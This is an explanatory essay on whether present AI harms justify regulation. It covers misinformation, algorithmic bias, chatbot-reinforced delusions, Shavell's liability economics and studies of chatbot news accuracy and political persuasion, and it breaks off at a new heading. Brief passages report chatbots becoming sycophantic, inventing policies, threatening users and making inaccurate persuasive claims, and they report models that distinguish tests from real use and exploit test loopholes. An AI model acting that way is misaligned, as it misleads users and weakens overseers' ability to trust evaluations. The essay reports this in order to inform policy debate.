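# Near-term AI harms as grounds for regulation: misinformation, algorithmic bias and chatbot-reinforced delusions

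## The argument for regulating AI on present harms

Many researchers, campaigners and lawmakers want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) because of harm it already does. Some of them also fear that a future AI system could escape human control or kill everyone, while others think that fear absurd. Both groups can make the same case because it rests on present harm, which means damage that researchers have shown or people have credibly reported from AI systems in use today.

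The argument took its familiar shape in a dispute over an open letter in March 2023. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months; Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) gives the text. It cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known informally as "Stochastic Parrots", by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms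 right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the four wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

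### Three harms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately, sometimes using deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that did not happen. Misinformation can also come from a company's customer service chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline negligent, rejecting its defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm describes the case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*.

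Algorithmic bias means unjustified, systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people or how often it makes errors about them. According to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, Detroit police arrested a man named Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched him to surveillance camera images, and he spent 30 hours in jail. Showing bias requires counting errors and finding that they affect one group more often than another, so a single false match is not enough.

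A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Some people have reportedly developed delusions, or become more convinced of existing ones, during long conversations with a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but that is not a recognised diagnosis, and "chatbot-reinforced delusion" is more exact. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him, and the chatbot might agree that the signs are worrying. After some weeks of this, his family might no longer be able to talk him out of the belief.

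These harms come from quite different systems. Bender (2026) observes that "artificial intelligence" still has no precise definition and that people apply it to protein prediction, chess programs, recommendation systems, photograph matching and text generators. Michael Lind, who opposes a comprehensive AI law, starts from the same observation in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) and concludes that governments should regulate uses in particular sectors. "AI causes harm" is therefore too coarse a claim to support a rule, which has to specify the system, the harm and the people affected.

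### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI products now in use cause identifiable harm.
2. The harm traces to choices that the makers of those products control.
3. Markets and existing law do not correct the harm enough.
4. Therefore new rules, or stronger enforcement of the old ones, are justified, and nobody needs to appeal to a future catastrophe.

Few proponents write the argument out this way, though the legal scholar Sharma (2025) comes close in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Sharma describes AI as "wrong, biased, and manipulative", blames engineering decisions for these flaws, and notes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. The conclusion also needs some reason to think that a rule would do more good than harm, since regulators can make a market failure worse.

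### What the makers control

The DAIR authors stressed the makers' responsibility, writing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Gebru made the same point in a September 2026 WIRED interview (quoted in Moskovitz, 2026). When a bridge collapses, she said, nobody analyses why it decided to. People ask "who is the person who built this bridge to be so flimsy?"

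How far the comparison holds for a chatbot depends on how companies build it. A chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to predict and write language. The model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. Engineers run text through it, have it guess each next word or fragment of a word, and adjust the numbers to make the actual next word or fragment slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently. This training rewards likely continuations, so a false refund policy can be as likely as a true one when the model writes for an airline. The model also learns prejudices that are common in its training text, just as it learns other patterns.

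A second stage of training turns this text predictor into something that answers questions agreeably. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train another model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well on the prediction. Much of a modern chatbot's politeness and usefulness comes from this stage. But raters may prefer an answer because it is right or because it agrees with them, and the chatbot learns whatever they reward. When they reward agreement, the chatbot becomes sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth. Sycophancy matters most in companion chatbots, which people design or use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. "Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk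 of extreme harms" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

The makers of an AI system choose its training text, the instructions to raters, the tests before release and the release date, but they do not choose each answer. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, say that one root cause of AI harm is that nobody knows how to design systems that reliably behave exactly as their designers intend. Some harms are easier to trace to a particular decision. Brauner and Chan describe an algorithm that was meant to allocate health care by need, but someone wrongly chose past spending as the measure of need when they could have chosen another. Because less money had gone to Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.

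In the abstract, Sharma blames both engineers who lack the knowledge to make a better system and engineers whose employers tell them not to. The difference matters for what a law should demand. If a company knew of a safer design and rejected it, the bridge comparison is fair. If no one knows how to remove a fault, the company still decides whether to sell the product, to whom and with what warnings, and a sensible law would regulate those decisions.

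### Liability, enforcement and new rules

Governments can address harms through liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay afterwards, usually through a lawsuit. They can also use advance regulation, which imposes duties such as testing, disclosure or licensing before any harm occurs. A third option is consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce it without waiting for an injured customer to sue.

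Chisholm, writing in October 2026, thinks existing law already covers most of these harms. Fraud law applies whether or not AI is used, negligence law covers developers and the businesses that use their products, and civil-rights statutes apply to hiring and lending by algorithm. Judges also learn from real disputes, while the drafters of a broad statute would have to guess. Chisholm would allow a rule before anyone is hurt only if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and tailor the remedy to it. This objection doesn't challenge the argument for regulation beyond its claim that current law is inadequate.

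The Air Canada case fits Chisholm's argument well because the false statement and the customer who relied on it were both easy to identify. Bias is harder to address in court. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes the automated tools that banks, employers and courts use as "often invisible to those judged by them", and someone who does not know that software rejected their application is unlikely to sue over it. Sharma doubts that either lawsuits or government can address these harms alone, and would require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products, much as doctors need one to practise.

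Other critics of the industry mainly want prosecutors to use the laws they have. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote in a September 2026 post that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Lind cites the post as evidence that Khan agrees existing law, with modifications, is adequate, but Khan also calls there for pursuing new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". Gebru made a similar argument on 1 October, two days after President Trump and leading technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. In an interview in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru accused the companies of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

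### What proponents think about the future

Gebru also called the claims of existential risk overblown. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, writing of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". They also denied that language models can reason, a judgement now outdated by later models, but wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography occur whether or not models can reason. In Focal News' *UW's Emily Bender* (2026), from the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Bender again complained that hype steers regulators towards hypothetical risks while workers and communities face concrete harms.

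A more moderate group thinks catastrophe is possible but a poor guide to policy. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" but accept that some research on it is worthwhile. They object to prioritizing it because legislatures can pass only so many laws, researchers have limited time, and longer-range forecasts involve more unknowns. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that classes AI with electricity and the internet.

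Some people argue for regulation on the basis of present harms without dismissing larger future risks. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for research on bias in commercial AI systems, wrote in October 2023 of being "excoded", which means losing a loan, a job interview, a home or an organ transplant to an algorithm's decision. In the same essay, which AIPressRoom reprints as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she writes, "I am not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems." VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, endorsed a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". The new statement came from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and called for policy based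 on existing research into harm. More than 250 people signed it, including Gebru and Buolamwini. Alan Chan also signed it, having earlier signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The argument that present harms justify rules does not depend on the claim that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. That claim is about politics and attention, and it could be wrong without weakening the case for a rule on biased lending. Whether such rules would also reduce larger dangers is a separate dispute. Some writers on the left now take those dangers seriously, including Futrelle (2026) in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

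### Provable to whom?

Everyone in this coalition claims that present harm can be observed, which is the kind of evidence some opponents of regulation ask for. Bolt (2026), in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, argues from free-market premises that practical effects should guide AI policy rather than predictions. Anyone who relies on present harm has to demonstrate it, and once they do, those who accept Bolt's test have to take it seriously.

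For most injuries this means showing both general causation (the product can cause that kind of harm) and specific causation (it caused the harm in a particular case). Sharma's abstract says that AI has "convinced people to commit suicide", which asserts both. A transcript may show what a chatbot wrote before a death, but it does not by itself show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Scientists mostly study general causation. They commonly call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They then look for replication by other teams and for a study design, ideally a randomised trial, that rules out other explanations. Reports of individual patients can alert them to a problem but cannot show how common it is.

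A civil court has to decide about one person, and usually asks whether the claim is more likely true than not. This standard is often easier to meet than the scientist's test, but it can be harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 people who never use a product develop some illness in a year, and that 15 in every 100,000 heavy users do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the product accounts for 5 of those 15 cases, which establishes general causation. Yet without other evidence, the chance that the product caused any one heavy user's illness is only one in three. In general the chance is (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk, and it exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2. Some US courts have treated a doubling of risk as a threshold for this reason. Among a million heavy users the product would cause 50 extra illnesses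 a year, but none of those 50 people could win on the statistics alone.

The early stages of a lawsuit prove much less. A US federal judge who lets a complaint go forward has normally decided only that the allegations, if true, would make a plausible claim, and a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided.

A legislature could act on those 50 illnesses, or on far weaker evidence. Lawmakers have no burden of proof, and US courts uphold most economic regulation if a legislature could rationally have thought it useful. The main exception is laws that restrict speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation but did not prove causation. That exception may matter a good deal for AI regulation, since much of what AI produces is text and images.

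Better records of AI's harms would help scientists, courts and legislatures, and *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) proposes a standardised, independently verified system for tracking those harms. But even perfect records would leave open what counts as "provable" for false content, bias and delusions, because scientists, courts and legislatures would each require different things from the records.

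## When a proven harm justifies a rule

Proof that a product hurts people may not justify a rule, because a company that expects the injured to sue already has a motive to make the product safer. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when that motive is strong enough and when governments should regulate in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

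Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which is a good arrangement if the company understands its own risks better than an official would. Sometimes the official knows more, as when a small business buys a hiring program without knowing how often such programs go wrong, while an agency has examined dozens of them. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that lawsuits also draw on victims' knowledge of how the harm happened, so they work less well when only a government investigation could find that out.

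A company also can't lose more than it owns. If it has $20 million and could cause $200 million of harm, the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to prevent the last $180 million. It also has less reason to be careful when few victims are likely to sue, as happens when a harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly across many people.

Courts spend money only after someone claims an injury, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that they cost, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

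Shavell thought the law of the time mostly got this right. It left ordinary accidents to the courts and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment.

### A safeguard the company skips

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a companion paper, expresses part of this as a formula. A company spends *x* on care and then has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing a harm of size *h*. The best outcome for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that a harm leads to a successful suit and *y* is what the company owns. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the company takes too little care.

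For example, suppose that a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $200 million harm from 10% to 2%, and that only 30% of such harms lead to a successful suit. The figures are invented.

| Expected cost ($ million) | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 0 | 10 |
| Harm to everyone | 20 | 4 |
| **Total for society** | **20** | **14** |
| Damages the company pays | 6 | 1.2 |
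| **Total for the company** | **6** | **11.2** |

The safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $16 million of expected harm, so society would benefit from it. The company doesn't install it because doing so would save only $4.8 million in damages. This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that installed the safeguard would owe nothing and would save the whole $6 million in damages, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

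Under strict liability, the company would buy the safeguard only if at least 62.5% of harms led to a successful suit. Even if every victim sued and won, a company worth less than $125 million would not buy it, because it could not lose enough money to justify the purchase.

A court could correct for the missing lawsuits by raising damages. Shavell's 2008 article gives the multiplier as 1/*q*, so a $200 million harm would lead to an award of about $667 million. But a company worth less than about $417 million would still skip the safeguard, so higher damages work only on companies worth more than that. A legal requirement to install the safeguard would work on all companies, and would be worth having if it cost less than $6 million to enforce.

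### How the three harms fare

Whether misinformation justifies a rule depends on where it comes from. When a company's chatbot misinforms a customer, as Air Canada's did, the customer knows whom to blame and the company can usually pay. The main weakness of relying on lawsuits is that many such losses are smaller than the cost of suing. Shavell observes that nobody will sue over such a loss, even if a trivial expense would have prevented it.

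A deepfake that circulates before an election is much harder for a court to deal with. Its maker may be anonymous and poor, and each person it misleads has lost very little. So *q* is close to zero, which favours a rule. But officials often know no more than anyone else about whether a disputed claim is true, which is a reason against a rule that requires them to decide.

The case for advance regulation is strongest for bias in lending or hiring. A rejected applicant sees one decision, and discrimination usually shows only across thousands. The lender holds those records but may never have compared outcomes between groups, perhaps because it would rather not know. Most lenders can afford to pay damages, but that hardly matters if few applicants find out they have a claim. Requiring lenders to compare outcomes should also cost much less than a separate lawsuit for each applicant.

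Delusions are the hardest of the three harms to classify. A person who has one is unlikely to sue while it lasts. If the person dies, the family may well sue. A large developer can pay damages, but a small maker of companion chatbots might not be able to. The family also has to prove specific causation, which statistics alone cannot do unless the product more than doubles the risk. If the increase is smaller, *q* could be close to zero even for a company whose product is making people ill.

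Even when a proven harm seems to make a strong case for regulation, officials may not know which change to a chatbot would help. The company has the transcripts and can test alternatives. If officials choose the wrong safeguard, it could cost a great deal and protect nobody.

### How much evidence to demand

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, quote an unnamed Big Tech executive who opposed regulating AI "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". People who support regulation because of present harms can accept this condition and reply that AI already causes such harm. The two sides would then disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

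Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in October 2026, telling Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). In general terms, he is right. Even with the safeguard, the product in the table has a 2% chance of causing a $200 million harm, and nobody should ban it for that if its benefits are large enough. But a company that pays for only 30% of the harm it causes will accept too much harm.

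A larger and more varied group asks for "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford research centre, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

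That last position is more moderate than it may sound, since it requires strong evidence only for rules that are costly or hard to reverse.

Casper and colleagues reply that high standards of evidence favour doing nothing, partly because companies decide what outsiders can study. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never publicly explained the technical choices behind it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A language model trained not to insult an ethnic group, for instance, may still associate that group with subtler stereotypes that few standard tests detect.

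The authors add that industry pays for much of the research, and complain that five of the seventeen researchers had not disclosed ties to companies. They also compare recent calls for evidence with a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress opposing action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the evidence about a particular AI product is good enough.

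Their better argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, the way an ingredient ban limits food makers. Process rules govern how developers do it, and the authors' example is the nutrition label. They argue that ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

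Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the danger in the earlier example exists. The safeguard then prevents $8 million of expected harm, so requiring it for $10 million would be a mistake. Now suppose that a $1 million reporting duty would settle whether the danger is real. Half the time, lawmakers would learn that it is and could then require the safeguard, for a net gain of $6 million. The reporting duty is therefore worth $3 million on average, three times its cost. Evidence too weak to justify the safeguard can still justify the reporting duty, unless lawmakers would learn nothing useful from the reports or would ignore them.

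The two sides now disagree less. In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three colleagues, this time disclosing company ties, recommended that governments require disclosure from major AI companies, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. They agreed that policy should help produce evidence faster.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects accumulates slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

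As the report acknowledges, the dilemma is most serious where there is the least scientific evidence, so it doesn't apply equally to every present harm. This edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias. It counts harms from AI-generated media among those with robust evidence, but notes that nobody has good data on how common or severe they are. Delusions come closer to posing the dilemma. According to the report, companion apps already have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal. A careful study of such effects could take years, and by then companies will probably have replaced the chatbots it examined.

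### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 duties and institutions that would help, including risk assessments, whistleblower protection and registers of advanced models. Three kinds of measures would help most with the harms discussed here.

**Incident reporting** means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system has caused harm. Volunteers already collect public reports, but Arnold and Toner want a government system with powers of investigation, like those for aviation accidents. The law would have to specify who must report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. It should also require companies to disclose how many people used the product. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether 500 reports of delusions reflect a dangerous chatbot or just a popular one. They would also need to know how often similar people develop delusions without using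 a chatbot.

**Audits** are formal reviews of a system's performance and effects, or of whether a company follows its own procedures and the law. An auditor with a bank's full lending records can compare error rates between groups, which no rejected applicant can do. But auditors paid by the company have a reason to please it. Arnold and Toner suggest a public body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. A clean result may also mean little. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or money.

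**Researcher access** would let people outside the companies check what the companies report. Many developers' terms of service forbid the methods researchers use to get past a chatbot's safeguards, so researchers who run honest tests can lose their accounts or face legal threats. In May 2024, some 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for good-faith research. A safe harbor would help researchers study what a chatbot will write, but to study delusions they also need real conversations. These contain some of the most private things people type, so a right of access would need strict limits on who sees them.

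US regulators can already demand some of this information. The FTC has used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer questions for a study of companion chatbots. In June 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that lawmakers' debates revolved around anecdotes and prominent incidents, and that the agency's forthcoming report could supply the empirical evidence they needed (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

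Better records would also make lawsuits more effective. Without a legal duty to keep them, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design fault may later implicate the company in court. If the law required risk assessments and let courts compare a company's assessments with its competitors', more injured people could prove their cases. In the worked example, the company would install the safeguard without being ordered to if the share of harms leading to successful suits rose from 30% to 62.5%.

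### Is existing law enough?

Many opponents of new rules, including Chisholm, say that existing rules already cover these harms. This objection is convincing where a victim can identify the harm and prove who caused it. A special statute on false refund policies, for example, would add very little.

But a law can cover a harm without doing much to prevent it. In the worked example, the law entitles every victim to full compensation, and the company still skips the safeguard. Those who argue that existing law is enough would have to show that injured people discover their injuries, sue and win often enough to change what companies do. It seems doubtful that victims of biased lending do.

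Opponents of new rules can fairly argue that governments should first enforce existing laws harder. Consumer protection cases, which don't depend on a customer suing, raise the chance that a careless company pays. This argument holds for many cases of deception but is weaker for harms that leave no visible trace, because enforcers can't act on what they don't know about. Enforcement also works poorly when nobody is sure who is responsible, a problem that Arnold and Toner say has held back cybersecurity for years. They want lawmakers to settle how far AI developers are liable, and courts would still decide the cases under such a statute.

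### Costs and mistakes

Rules can also take useful services away from people. A regulator usually can't judge each company's risk separately, so in Shavell's companion model it sets one standard for all companies. Suppose a second company sells a similar product that could cause only $50 million of harm. The same safeguard would prevent $4 million of expected harm there and still cost $10 million, a net loss of $6 million. That cancels the whole gain from imposing it on the first company. The second company might also withdraw a product that was worth having.

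Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability. Regulation sets a modest minimum, and companies that pose greater risks do more because they fear lawsuits. The minimum can be lower than it would have to be under regulation alone, which spares safer companies some expense. The combination stops helping when lawsuits are so rare, or companies so poor, that liability leads no company to do more than the minimum. On this reasoning, biased lending needs a fairly demanding rule, while a chatbot company that expects lawsuits from bereaved families might need only a light one.

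Casper and colleagues say that process rules cost much less than substantive ones and that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. They would apply many of the duties only to the most advanced, or "frontier", systems, and they defend using development cost or computing power as a rough way to identify them. This limit spares small companies a lot of paperwork but suits present harms badly. A simple scoring program that runs on a laptop can discriminate against thousands of borrowers, and a small company can build a companion chatbot on someone else's model. A rule about present harm should apply based on what a product does and how many people it affects.

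The worry that early rules will lock in mistakes is also reasonable. Suppose a law required every chatbot to pass a particular safety test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so in a few years the test might show little about safety while companies still had to pay for it. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by specifying the result they want and leaving the method open, or by making a rule expire unless they renew it. Neither works perfectly, because results can be hard to measure, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want it renewed to keep out new competitors.

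Reporting duties are easier to correct than bans, but some critics fear that they will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that this might happen, but only if the information persuaded lawmakers to act, and they argue that a democracy should not protect itself from information about the products it uses. Their argument is mostly convincing, although lawmakers can overreact to a few shocking reports, especially if they don't know how many people used the product without trouble.

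## False and misleading content: how AI produces it and whom it persuades

A chatbot may answer a sincere question wrongly without anyone intending it to. A campaign may instruct a chatbot to persuade voters of a view, or someone may use AI to make and spread a fake picture, recording or news story. Journalists have audited chatbots' answers, and political scientists have run randomised experiments on their arguments. The effects of fakes are harder to study because people usually see them during an election campaign, when many other things may also be influencing them.

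### Wrong answers

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer a question about the news. A language model then writes the answer from the text of the pages found. The answer can be wrong because the search turned up a bad page, or because the model wrote something the page doesn't support.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of such answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", which means adding a judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant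 issues.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The chatbots differed a good deal:

| Chatbot | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% figure covers all answers with a significant issue, not only false ones. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, at 31% of all answers, and a true statement with no source counts as poorly sourced. The journalists found significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, in 20% of answers. Gemini also raises the total considerably, and the figure for the other three chatbots together is about 34%.

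Some of the mistakes were serious. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini took its answer from a satirical radio segment, presented the jokes as fact and altered a quotation. The link it gave led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of this. The chatbots did worst on stories that were changing quickly or hard to interpret. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

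The test was slightly artificial because each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they fear losing readers to chatbots and want more control over how AI companies use their work. It is also unclear from the 45% figure whether chatbots do worse than a hurried person with a search engine.

The figures are also getting old. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first round of tests, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of this audit. Companies have since released much better models. The audit is good evidence that popular products often misreported the news in mid-2025, but the rate today may well be lower.

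The effect of these errors on people is less clear. The EBU cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week, and BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Americans seem warier, at least about elections. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports a survey by a foundation of American political consultants. Only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it to research a race, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. People who distrust a source may still absorb what it tells them. The audit looked only at the AI's answers, so it can't show how often that happens. Researchers would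 have to test people's beliefs before and after they read a wrong answer.

### Chatbots that argue

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and factual, and the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Nature* published the study in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises it.

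A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after three rounds of messages about policy, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). That is roughly four times the effect of the traditional advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. AIhub reports it as 1.51 points, while Czarnek, one of the study's authors, told Polskie Radio it was 2.3.

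Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The team also found effects of 10 points or more when it tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, about which voters presumably had weaker initial opinions. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

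A small shift on such a scale may not change how someone votes. A person whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still strongly prefers Trump and will probably vote for him.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study that *Science* published the same week, looked at what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking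 to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then measured how much each change to a chatbot added:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the replies of an open model | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
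| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

The second model in this table had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so limits on only the largest companies would not keep persuasive chatbots from people who would misuse them.

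Personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people have worried that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter's weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, and found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Their result is probably the better guide, because they had enough participants to detect differences that a smaller study could easily miss.

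Chatbots were most consistently persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the claims became less reliable as their number grew. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those settings, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all settings. This is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

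The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A chatbot pushed to produce more facts seems to run short of true ones.

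Regulating persuasive AI as a form of misinformation may not make it much less persuasive. If falsehood is a by-product, a company could remove most of the false claims and still sell a very persuasive chatbot. Some people would still object because such a chatbot gives great influence to whoever controls it, but that objection is about power and needs different evidence. The errors may also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though they had been told to stick to facts.

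*Science* and *Nature* published these results in late 2025, but the studies tested older models, and chatbots have since become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

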